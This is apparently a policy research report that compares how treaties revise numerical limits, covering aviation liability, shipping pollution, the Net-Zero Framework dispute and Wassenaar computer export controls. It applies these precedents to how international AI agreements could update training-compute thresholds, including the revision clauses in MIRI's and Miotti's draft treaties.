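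The formula is useful because skipping a revision only delays the correction for inflation. ICAO left the limit unchanged at the second review, but the third review measured prices from the 2009 revision, so it still counted the inflation from before the second.

ICAO notified 140 parties of the 2024 revision, according to Clyde & Co's *Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2024), so at least 71 would have had to disapprove to stop it. A clause that i-law reproduces excludes regional organisations such as the EU from this count. Governments have little reason to organise such a majority, because each revision only restores the value they accepted when they joined. A fixed-capability rule for compute would have a similar justification, because it lowers the threshold to preserve the original policy.

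### Shipowners' liability: a vote with a ceiling

A 1976 convention limits how much a shipowner must pay for all the claims from one accident, and the limit rises with the size of the ship. The *Protocol of 1996 to amend the convention on limitation of liability* (1996), from the United Nations' International Maritime Organization (IMO), raised the limits and added a faster way to change them again.

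Under Article 8, at least half of the parties, and never fewer than six, must ask for a change. The proposal circulates for at least six months before it reaches the IMO's Legal Committee, where every party may vote. The committee must consider recent accidents, changes in the value of money, and the effect on the cost of insurance. Two thirds of the parties present and voting must approve the change, and at least half of all parties must be present.

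The article also requires the committee to wait five years after one change takes effect before it considers another. The committee cannot raise a limit above the 1996 figure plus 6 percent a year, compounded from 1 October 1996, or above three times the 1996 figure. *Amendment of limits*, an article in another liability convention, has the same two caps.

Once the committee has adopted a change, the parties have 18 months to object. If a quarter of them do, the change fails. Otherwise it takes effect after another 18 months and binds every party. A government that still disagrees can avoid the new limits only by leaving the Protocol, and it must give notice at least six months before the change takes effect.

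The Legal Committee used this procedure in April 2012 to raise the limits by 51 percent. Take a ship of 50,000 tons. Under the 1996 figures, its owner's limit for claims over deaths and injuries was:

2 million + (28,000 × 800) + (20,000 × 600) = 36.4 million SDR

The first term covers the first 2,000 tons, and the others apply a rate per ton to the next 28,000 and the last 20,000. An increase of 51 percent brings the limit to about 55 million SDR. The committee could have gone much further. About fifteen and a half years had passed since October 1996, so the yearly cap allowed limits of up to:

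1.06^15.5 ≈ 2.47 times the 1996 figures

For this ship, that would have been about 90 million SDR. The actual increase works out at 2.7 percent a year, less than half what the cap permitted.

The new limits took effect in June 2015, more than three years after the vote. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a compute threshold tied to a fixed capability would have to fall 27-fold in three years. A compute treaty would therefore need much shorter waiting periods, but caps could still be useful because a parliament would know when it ratified the treaty how far the number could move without its approval. Suppose the treaty let governments cut a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by no more than a factor of 3 a year and a factor of 100 in total. The threshold could then reach 10^23 FLOP after a little over four years, and any further cut would need ratification.

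However, negotiators would have to choose the caps before knowing how fast algorithms would improve. If efficiency improved sixteenfold a year, the whole hundredfold cut would have to happen within 20 months, and the yearly cap would prevent it. A cap tight enough to reassure a cautious parliament might leave the threshold permanently behind algorithmic progress.

### Ship pollution: silence as consent

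The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, has its technical rules in annexes, which the parties usually change by tacit acceptance. After a proposal has circulated for at least six months, the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC) can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The committee then sets a period of at least ten months for objections. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

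One such amendment, which made ships report their fuel consumption, had an objection deadline of 1 September 2017, according to an IMO resolution. Shipowners value the procedure because they know when a new rule will apply.

The committee can choose a stricter procedure, called explicit acceptance, when it adopts a change. The change then takes effect only once two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, have accepted it, and it binds only those parties. Any party can also declare that a change will not bind it without its express approval.

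The choice between the two procedures can decide whether a change takes effect. IMO counts 108 parties to Annex VI, which covers air pollution. Suppose that 50 of them support a change, 20 with less than half of the tonnage oppose it, and 38 never reach a decision. Under tacit acceptance the change takes effect, because stopping it would take 36 objections, and it binds all 88 parties that did not object. Under explicit acceptance the change fails, because it needs 72 acceptances and has only 50.

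The three treaties compare as follows:

| | Montreal Convention | 1996 Protocol | MARPOL annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | ICAO, by formula | Two thirds of the parties voting | Two thirds of the parties voting |
| Objections that stop it | A majority of the parties | A quarter of the parties | A third of the parties, or half of world tonnage |
| Shortest wait before it takes effect | 6 months | 36 months | 16 months |
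| Position of a party that objects | Bound | Bound unless it leaves | Keeps the old rule |

Changes under the Montreal Convention take effect soonest and are the hardest to block. Governments could accept this because the formula leaves little to argue about. Where a committee chooses the number, governments kept stronger powers to block it.

### The fight over the Net-Zero Framework

In April 2025 the MEPC approved the Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to Annex VI. The framework would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which account for more than 85 percent of emissions from international shipping. It would limit how much greenhouse gas a ship's fuel may produce per unit of energy, tighten that limit every year, and charge ships that exceed it. Part of the money would reward ships that use very clean fuels.

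Governments met again from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States had stayed away from the April meeting, but it then campaigned against the framework. According to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it.

At the October meeting, some governments proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the framework. BIMCO, an international shipping association, reports in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that many states backed the idea while others were determined to keep tacit acceptance. The drafters had assumed that the framework would become law 16 months after adoption, and had written fixed dates into it. If it had needed 72 separate acceptances, some duties could have been due to start before it became law. Ammonia Energy Association's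 *IMO* reports that the IMO itself says explicit acceptance rarely succeeds.

The committee never voted on which procedure to use. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* instead traces the vote to a suggestion from the IMO's staff. It reports that many countries that had not declared a position voted for the delay. Supporters worried about winning narrowly, because states with more than half of the world's tonnage could then have overturned the result by objecting. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* reports that Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea backed the framework in April but abstained in October.

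The adjournment also delayed a separate amendment on other air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic, as DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) notes. BIMCO considered that amendment uncontroversial. If a compute treaty's parties voted on a new threshold together with other business, a dispute over the threshold could delay that business too.

The extra year did not bring agreement. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that a working group met in late November and closed without an agreed text, although most of the states that spoke still supported the original design. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that several delegations now argued that Annex VI could not contain mandatory payments.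 The MEPC met on 30 November and extended its negotiations into the day reserved for an adoption vote.

*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that by 3 December, governments expected to continue in 2027 with a version of the framework that reopens the fuel limits. The framework's expected start had slipped from 2027 to 2029. The IMO Secretary-General warned that any substantive change must circulate for another six months before adoption, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). Another 16 months follow adoption, so a revised text would need at least 22 months to become law. On 4 December, states had not yet decided whether to reconvene the session that could adopt the framework, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026).

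### Does silence still count when the stakes are high?

The framework was never adopted, so the period for objections, when silence counts as acceptance, never began. Its opponents had easier ways to stop it. They could ask for explicit acceptance, question whether the annex was the right place for it, or postpone the vote. The adjournment needed only a simple majority and let undecided governments avoid taking a side. Tacit acceptance removes the delay caused by busy parliaments, but it does little to stop governments that are determined to prevent a change.

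The framework is an unusually hard test, though. BIMCO points out that it went far beyond MARPOL's usual small adjustments, since it would have created a fund and collected very large sums. Changing the number in an existing compute threshold would be closer to a routine change, like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, so opponents would have fewer legal arguments against it. But a large cut to the threshold could bring many more developers under the rules, and their home states could respond as the United States and Saudi Arabia did.

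A compute treaty could at least prevent the argument about procedure by making tacit acceptance the only way to change the threshold. MARPOL lets the committee choose explicit acceptance each time it adopts a change, so opponents can contest the procedure as well as the change itself. Some governments might refuse to join if tacit acceptance were the only option, unless they had other protection, such as the caps in the 1996 Protocol. Negotiators could also count each deadline from the day a change takes effect, rather than fix calendar dates, so that no duty would already be overdue when a postponed change took effect.

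MARPOL's tonnage test would work poorly for an AI compute threshold. It already gives great weight to a few countries with large ship registries, such as Liberia and Panama, and a version based on AI chips could give the United States a veto, as votes weighted by computing power would.

### Could a formula work for compute?

A formula would avoid most of these fights, because governments would vote on it once and then let the depositary apply it. For a fixed-capability rule, it could be:

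new threshold = old threshold × (efficiency index at the last revision / efficiency index now)

If the index rose from 100 to 300, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^24. Developers could predict the change by following the index, and lobbyists would have no vote to influence. If an early figure turned out to be wrong, the next revision could correct it, as long as it used the accumulated change, as ICAO does with inflation.

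ICAO can rely on price indices that national statistical offices already publish by established methods, but no official index of algorithmic efficiency exists. Published estimates of yearly progress differ so widely that governments that disagreed about the threshold would argue about which index to use instead.

To build an index, states would first have to agree on a level of capability and a test for it. The choice of level matters because MIRI's estimates varied enormously from one level to another. The test would also have to measure abilities relevant to the danger the treaty addresses. The computation needed to train a capable model might fall much sooner for mathematics than for biology, and an index based on general benchmarks would then give the wrong threshold for biological weapons. The agency running the test would need to keep the questions secret and replace any that leaked.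 It would also have to set how much computation a model may use to answer, since more time to reason can make up for less training.

The agency would then look for the smallest training run that produced a model able to pass. Suppose the smallest run took 10^25 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^24 the next. The index would rise fivefold, and the threshold would fall to a fifth of its old level. But the second model was below the old threshold during training, so its developer had no duty to report it. An index therefore needs a second, lower threshold at which developers must disclose their training compute and submit the model for testing. If that reporting threshold were a tenth of the main one, the agency could still miss any model that reached the capability with a twentieth of the main threshold's compute. The agency could fill some gaps by paying for its own training experiments at scales small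 enough to afford.

Companies would also have reasons to distort the results. One model could set the efficiency index, whereas no single shop can noticeably change a country's inflation rate. A developer that wanted a high threshold could keep its most efficient model private, train it to fail the test, or overstate the computation it had used. Overstating would bring no new duties if the model was already above the threshold. A large company might prefer a low threshold, so that its smaller rivals had to comply too. It could understate its computation or train a small model specifically to pass. Averaging several models would reduce each one's influence, but only a few developers may have a model near the required level.

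Governments could also try to influence the index by arguing for tests on which their own developers' models looked weak or inefficient. An independent agency with the right to inspect training records would make all of this harder, but states would have to trust it with some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

A compute treaty would need different timing from the Montreal Convention's. If efficiency tripled each year, the gain would pass a 10 percent trigger in about a month. The treaty could use a larger trigger, such as a doubling, which would occur about every seven and a half months at that rate. A rule that tracks the frontier would be easier to index, because it requires only the size of the largest training runs.

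States could also write a fixed yearly cut into the treaty instead of using an index. If they cut the threshold threefold a year and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be four times too high after two years, compared with 36 times too high if they had left it unchanged.

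## What happened when states shared a limit on computer performance?

Since the early 1990s, groups of governments have agreed on how fast a computer can be before a company needs a licence to export it to certain countries. This is the closest technical precedent for a shared compute threshold, although it applies to a machine's speed rather than the total computation used in a training run. The governments raised the limit many times as ordinary computers became faster, and once replaced the formula for measuring performance. More recently, Russia, which has a veto, has blocked new controls, so other members have adopted some of them separately.

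### A list agreed by consensus

During the Cold War, Western allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Its 17 members began negotiating a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in November 1993 and agreed on it in December 1995, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The arrangement had 42 members by 2023, including Russia. It keeps lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

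Members propose changes to the lists, and an annual meeting approves those that achieve consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules. Each government then applies the new list through its own law. As with the Basel Committee's standards, changes don't need ratification, but any member can block them.

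Members also had to compromise on the numbers. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed raising CoCom's limit to 500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. CoCom settled on 260, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) records. In a separate supercomputer agreement with Japan, the United States wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS and got 1,500.

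Tying the limit to advances in computing might have avoided some of this bargaining. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested this approach, but governments went on negotiating each number.

### Three decades of rising limits

The United States also set its own limits, which from 1996 varied with the buyer's country. The US limits in the table from that year on applied to a group that included China, India and Russia. Most of these figures come from *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002), two reviews by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The main sources for the shared limit are US notices such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) and *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).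 WT stands for weighted teraflops, the unit of the newer formula.

| Date | Shared limit | Separate US limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | | 195 MTOPS, for supercomputers |
| Early 1994 | 260 MTOPS | 1,500 MTOPS, for supercomputers |
| January 1996 | | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
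| December 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | |
| 2009, 2011 and 2013 | Three increases, to 8.0 WT | |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT | |
| By 2021 | 29 WT | |
| December 2021 | 70 WT | |

The average yearly increase follows from the first and last limits in each unit:

yearly factor = (last limit / first limit)^(1 / number of years)

The shared limit rose from 260 to 190,000 MTOPS in almost nine years, or about 2.1-fold a year. The US limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in a little over eight years, or about 2.3-fold a year. Under the newer formula, the shared limit grew more slowly, from 0.75 to 70 WT in sixteen years, or about 1.33-fold a year. This pace was nearly the same before and after 2015.

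Even a compute threshold that tracked the frontier would have to rise much faster than this limit did. The limit rose 93-fold between 2005 and 2021, and the largest training runs would grow by about that much in three years if they grew 4.5-fold a year. When the members raised the limit from 29 to 70 WT, they expected the new figure to last for a few years. At that rate of growth in training runs, a compute threshold raised by the same factor would be out of date in about seven months.

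### Why the formula had to change

The old formula, called composite theoretical performance, rated each processing unit by how quickly it could do arithmetic. It then adjusted for the length of the numbers the unit handled and combined the results into a score for the whole machine. A company could calculate this score from the computer's design without running the machine.

Clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work on a problem together, made the result much less useful. By 1999, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. A year later the United States set its limit for a single machine at 28,000, so a buyer in a restricted country could legally import smaller computers and exceed the limit by linking them. GAO printed a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India. However, experts at American weapons laboratories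 cautioned that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

The formula also ranked individual machines badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, a feature added to cheap processors for handling video and sound. This could make them look up to twice as capable at scientific work as they were. The old formula also underrated vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and suit many military calculations.

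The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on long, high-precision numbers and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

Speeds are in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. A 2-teraflop machine with vector processors has an APP of 1.8 WT, so it needed a licence under the 2005 limit of 0.75 WT. A machine of the same speed with ordinary processors has an APP of 0.6 WT, so it did not. American officials derived the weights from benchmark tests and called the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors a rough approximation. They also took into account that Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The new formula could not prevent anyone from building a cluster, but it let governments stop requiring licences for machines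 that buyers could assemble themselves.

Officials then had to convert several lesser limits that still used the old unit. For each, they found a chip that scored about the same as the limit under the old formula, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS matched Intel's 386 processor, so it became 0.00001 WT. States that changed how they counted training compute could convert their threshold in a similar way, by recalculating the totals for models close to the old threshold.

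Replacing the formula took much longer than changing the numerical limit. Officials, companies and academics meeting in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. Experts then proposed alternatives that ranged from counting processors to measuring how fast data moved between them, but these were hard to define or needed more of the manufacturers' confidential data. The United States did not take a new formula to the Wassenaar members until April 2005, and they agreed on it that December.

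States spent most of those years deciding what to measure. A compute treaty could shorten that stage by scheduling reviews of both the measure and the threshold's value. It would also help if national laws referred to whatever measure the treaty uses, instead of naming a specific one. The US statute on reporting changes to Congress still named composite theoretical performance in 2023, seventeen years after the export rules had dropped it.

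### Were the increases justified?

A 1997 law requires the president to send Congress a report justifying each increase in the limit. The report must cover whether other countries sell comparable computers, what military uses such computers have, and how those uses would affect US security. GAO found the reports inadequate in every review.

The problem predated the law. A Stanford University study was key to the 1996 increase, but GAO's *Export Controls* found no evidence that restricted countries could freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. GAO (1998) added that officials had not worked out how fast a computer particular countries would need for military purposes other than nuclear weapons. The administration justified its July 1999 increase by calling some computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO could not assess the claim because no law or regulation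 defined those terms.

In August 2000 the administration chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected a 26,000-MTOPS computer to be widely available in early 2001. Its report discussed 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. The report did not disclose that clusters of computers could already reach 70,000 MTOPS.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 also began with industry, when an association of computer companies asked for it. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available early that year and named ten companies as suppliers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only Unisys was making one. Commerce had not done a formal market study because the industry had already made its case in informal contacts. Exporters also had little obvious need for a higher limit, since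 Commerce approved all but one of the 16 licence applications it received in 2001 for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS.

The departments disputed some of this criticism. Commerce insisted that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly and consulted other Wassenaar members. The State Department conceded that the report had gaps, but argued that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control anyway. In response, GAO cited a Defense Department analysis that found a cluster did not match a single fast machine. This seems to conflict with GAO's own 2000 report, which had treated clusters as proof that the controls were ineffective. Both GAO reports could be right if a determined government could build a cluster but would still work faster with an imported supercomputer.

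The disputes also show how the limit was set. Defense officials told GAO that the market and their view of what they could control, not military uses, had determined the figure of 190,000 MTOPS. That was 19 times the level at which an Energy Department agency had concluded in 2001 that computers would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers, which was an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS. A limit tied to that capability would have stayed near 10,000, or fallen as software improved.

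The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other Wassenaar members were still at 28,000, so American companies could sell many machines without a licence when competitors in those countries still needed one. State Department officials feared that acting alone would make it harder to reach consensus on other matters. The members did agree on this limit, adopting the American figure before the end of the year. A state that loosens a shared limit early gives the others a commercial reason to follow, but tightening a compute threshold early would give them a reason to wait.

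### From agreement to national law

The 1997 law also makes the government wait after it reports to Congress. In 2000 the wait was about six months. The new licensing limit of 28,000 MTOPS took effect immediately in August, but exporters had to notify Commerce of sales above 12,500 MTOPS until the following February. After a notification, any of three departments could object within ten days and force the exporter to apply for a licence.

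By 2006 the wait was down to 60 days. The table shows what happened after five Wassenaar decisions. Its sources are the notices already named, Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012).

| Wassenaar decision | Report to Congress | New US limit | Total delay |
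|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | February 2006 | April 2006 | 4 months |
| December 2009 | February 2011 | June 2011 | 18 months |
| December 2011 | March 2012 | July 2012 | 7 months |
| December 2015 | June 2016 | September 2016 | 9 months |
| December 2021 | January 2023 | March 2023 | 15 months |

The United States took almost eleven months on average, and the compulsory wait made up only two of them. In the two slowest cases, more than a year passed before the government sent its report. Congress may not have learned much from the procedure. The Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that many critics thought the notices contained too little about national security.

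Such delays do limited damage when a limit is rising, because the old limit is too strict for a while and some exporters lose sales. But when a compute threshold has to fall, a delay would leave it too loose. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the threshold would be about 2.7 times as high as it should be after eleven months.

### Controls without Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so the other members cannot easily overrule Russia. It also has no procedure for expelling a member, and an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024) points out that Russia would not vote for its own removal. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, Russia vetoed several additions to the control list, although the members still agreed on small updates.

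Some governments have therefore agreed on controls outside the list. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes this approach as an early step towards a new regime. In September 2024 the United States began waiving its licence requirement for exports of certain emerging technologies to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, had adopted or announced such controls. Each government still passes its own rules, but matching American ones makes trade with the United States easier.

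The EU's control list followed what the international regimes had agreed, so the EU needed its own legal route to adopt controls they had not agreed. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that in May 2024 EU ministers committed to working on a way to adopt controls that only Russia was blocking. The member states formally accepted a first set of commitments a year later. The European Commission then added quantum technology and advanced chips to the EU list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports.

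A second set followed in 2026 and tightened a computing limit. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the EU already controlled chips with a Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak computing power, of 6,000 or more. Since 20 November 2026 it has also controlled data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000, if they pack enough of that performance into a small area:

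performance density = Total Processing Performance / relevant chip area in mm²

The cut-off is a density of 5.92. A chip that scores 4,000 needs a licence if its area is 600 square millimetres, a density of 6.7, but not if its area is 800 square millimetres, a density of 5. The member states had accepted the commitment in April, and the rule became law across the EU about seven months later.

The same update shows what members could still agree on while Russia was taking part. Most of the changes from the international regimes relaxed old limits, such as those for industrial lasers and rechargeable batteries. One regime that does not include Russia, the Australia Group, tightened a limit. The group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, had controlled automated DNA synthesisers that build chains longer than 1,500 bases, and it lowered that threshold to 500.

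A compute agreement that relied on consensus would face the same danger, since a hostile member would want to block a tighter threshold. But excluding that member would weaken the agreement more than it would weaken export controls. Governments can refuse to sell chips to Russia without Russia's help, but they cannot make a developer in a non-member state test its models unless they control something the developer needs, such as chips or access to their markets.

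### Where the comparison stops

Governments raised the limits because licensing a computer serves little purpose once the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. Some people might argue similarly that once anyone can download an AI model with a dangerous capability, testing the next model with that capability protects nobody, so the threshold should rise. This argument is strongest for duties meant to stop a capability from spreading. It is weaker for duties such as reporting incidents or securing a model against theft, and it cannot justify raising the threshold before the capability has spread. A fixed-capability rule has to lower the threshold during that earlier period, and the history of the computer limits includes no example of governments doing so by consensus.

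Linking small machines defeated the old limits on each machine's speed, but it would not defeat a threshold on total training compute, which counts every operation, whichever machine performs it. The total can still become a poor guide to capability for other reasons, such as heavy use of computation after training, and states might then need a new measure, as they did in 2005.

Officials setting a compute threshold would also know less than the Wassenaar members do. Manufacturers publish specifications to sell their computers, and GAO could test a forecast by contacting ten companies. Training compute is often secret, so an outside reviewer might be unable to check a government's claim that a new threshold would catch every model with a given capability.

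## What do proposed AI agreements say about changing their thresholds?

No international AI agreement in force appears to contain a compute threshold, so the only clauses for revising one are in drafts by researchers and campaigners. In these drafts, the threshold is generally expected to fall as algorithms improve, but several say little about who could lower it or by what vote. The most detailed draft lets a single official change the threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.

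### What governments have agreed so far

Governments' agreements on AI have mostly been about principles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the G7's Hiroshima process and a UN advisory body among existing efforts. It reports a common complaint that many such initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The United States and China also reached an understanding in 2024, but it concerns AI's control over nuclear weapons rather than the training of models.

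The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they sketch a gradual route to it. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, later notify each other of training runs above an agreed threshold, and only then negotiate a ban. The first shared threshold would trigger only a notification, so setting it at the wrong level would do limited harm.

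### Where the drafts start

Most of the drafts ban training any model above their highest threshold, whereas the EU's threshold is not a ban. The treaty would therefore allow the models it was meant to prevent if that threshold were too high, and outlaw useful ones if it were too low.

The proposals differ widely on how much compute should trigger a ban on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that specify a number. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses 10^25 as an example. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre both set the ban at 10^27. Miotti's earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set it a thousand times lower, at 10^24.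 If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it improves a thousandfold in a little over six years.

Some proposals add an international laboratory. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), drafted by Tolga Bilge, would allow only a joint laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would prohibit anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Changing the lower threshold would change which models private companies could develop, so they would have a direct commercial interest in where it is set.

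MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of a 10^24 FLOP threshold. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, so the team chose a cautious figure, a little below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek's R1 model. They also assumed the agreement would take effect one to two years later, when models trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable.

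The draft cites earlier treaties with numerical caps, such as the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That limit did not need regular revision, because a kiloton is always the same amount of explosive energy. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which could let a compute threshold stay in place for much longer. But they expect some progress to continue, so their draft needs a way to change the threshold.

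### Drafts that leave the decision open

Miotti's proposed treaty would set two thresholds, a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21 FLOP. The parties would have to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. The treaty text says that dangerous systems will require less computation over time, and the summary says that both thresholds will need to come down.

The treaty lets the meeting "review" the threshold and "discuss possible changes", but does not state that it can adopt them. It has no voting rule, notice period or amendment article. It leaves changes to an international agency that the parties promise to negotiate later. Until that agency exists, the ordinary law of treaties would apply, and a new threshold would bind only the states that accepted it.

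A yearly meeting may also be too infrequent, since efficiency can improve several-fold between meetings. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

Lowering the threshold in Miotti's treaty would also outlaw existing models above the new limit, because the treaty bans possessing and using such systems as well as developing them, and it has no exception for models already trained. If a company lawfully trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the parties lowered the threshold to 3.3 × 10^23 a year later, everyone with a copy would have to stop using it. Governments whose companies relied on such models would have a strong reason to oppose any reduction. Scher and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their ban applies to training runs, so people could keep using finished models.

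Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regularly convening an expert panel to advise on new thresholds and giving regulators the power to act quickly on its advice, as the EU does by letting the Commission change its threshold. The panel would track how models score on a broad set of capability tests. If a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP now took 4 × 10^24, the panel could lower the threshold to that level, or below it for a safety margin. They think such tests are good enough to show that training has become more efficient, but shouldn't trigger a pause on their own because they can miss unknown dangers. They leave open which tests to use.

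### A change that lasts thirty days

Scher and colleagues propose a technical body and an Executive Council that supervises it. The technical body monitors training runs and can test the resulting models to see whether the thresholds need revising. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China. It can act only if both agree, and either can veto a decision by the technical body.

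The Director-General, who heads the technical body, normally proposes changes to the Council. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that must be monitored, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes expire after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same thresholds and thirty-day rule but a larger council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by simple majority vote.

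The table compares the revision rules of the three drafts.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring above 10^22 | The same | Ban above 10^24, regulation above 10^21 |
| Who proposes a change | Director-General | Director-General | Left blank |
| Who decides | Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China | Director-General for 30 days, then a majority of a 15-member council | A future agency |
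| Notice | None in an emergency, otherwise left blank | None in an emergency | Left blank |
| Direction | Up or down | Up or down | Expected to fall, but the agency may lift the ban once it can build such systems safely |
| When states are bound | At once in an emergency, otherwise left blank | At once in an emergency | Left blank |
| Deadlock | The old number returns after 30 days | A vote after 24 hours | Left blank |

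Neither of the first two drafts forbids using the emergency power to raise the threshold, but an official could hardly argue that keeping the lower threshold for a few more weeks posed a security risk. The power is therefore useful mainly for lowering the threshold, which suits a fixed-capability rule.

Both drafts also allow exemptions for activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. These exemptions can loosen the ban without changing the threshold. In the book's draft, an exemption needs the support of two thirds of the council, while raising the threshold for everyone needs only a simple majority. The draft gives no reason for this difference, which may not be deliberate.

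### A sudden gain in efficiency

If researchers discovered a training method that needed 7.2 times less computation, the Director-General would have to lower the ban threshold from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, to keep the same capabilities under control. Ho and colleagues attributed a gain of this size to the transformer, and Scher and colleagues use it as an example of progress that comes with little warning.

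The emergency clause would handle this part well. Governments could order developers not to start runs above the new threshold, and thirty days would give the technical body time to examine the discovery. The draft also limits runs above the monitoring threshold to methods on an approved list, so even if no threshold changed, developers could not use the new method in those runs until the technical body added it to the list.

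Small clusters are harder to deal with. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, without monitoring. The team calculated that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough for the authorities to notice. With the new method, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 101 days. To restore the two-year margin, the Director-General would have to lower the unmonitored limit to about two chips.

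Owners could not comply quickly with an emergency reduction in the cluster threshold. The draft gives countries 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities when the agreement begins, but it sets no period for doing so after a later change. The reduction could therefore expire before most of the newly covered chips reached a monitored facility. A clause that changes several limits at once needs a different timetable for each, because a developer can cancel a planned training run in a day, while moving hardware takes months.

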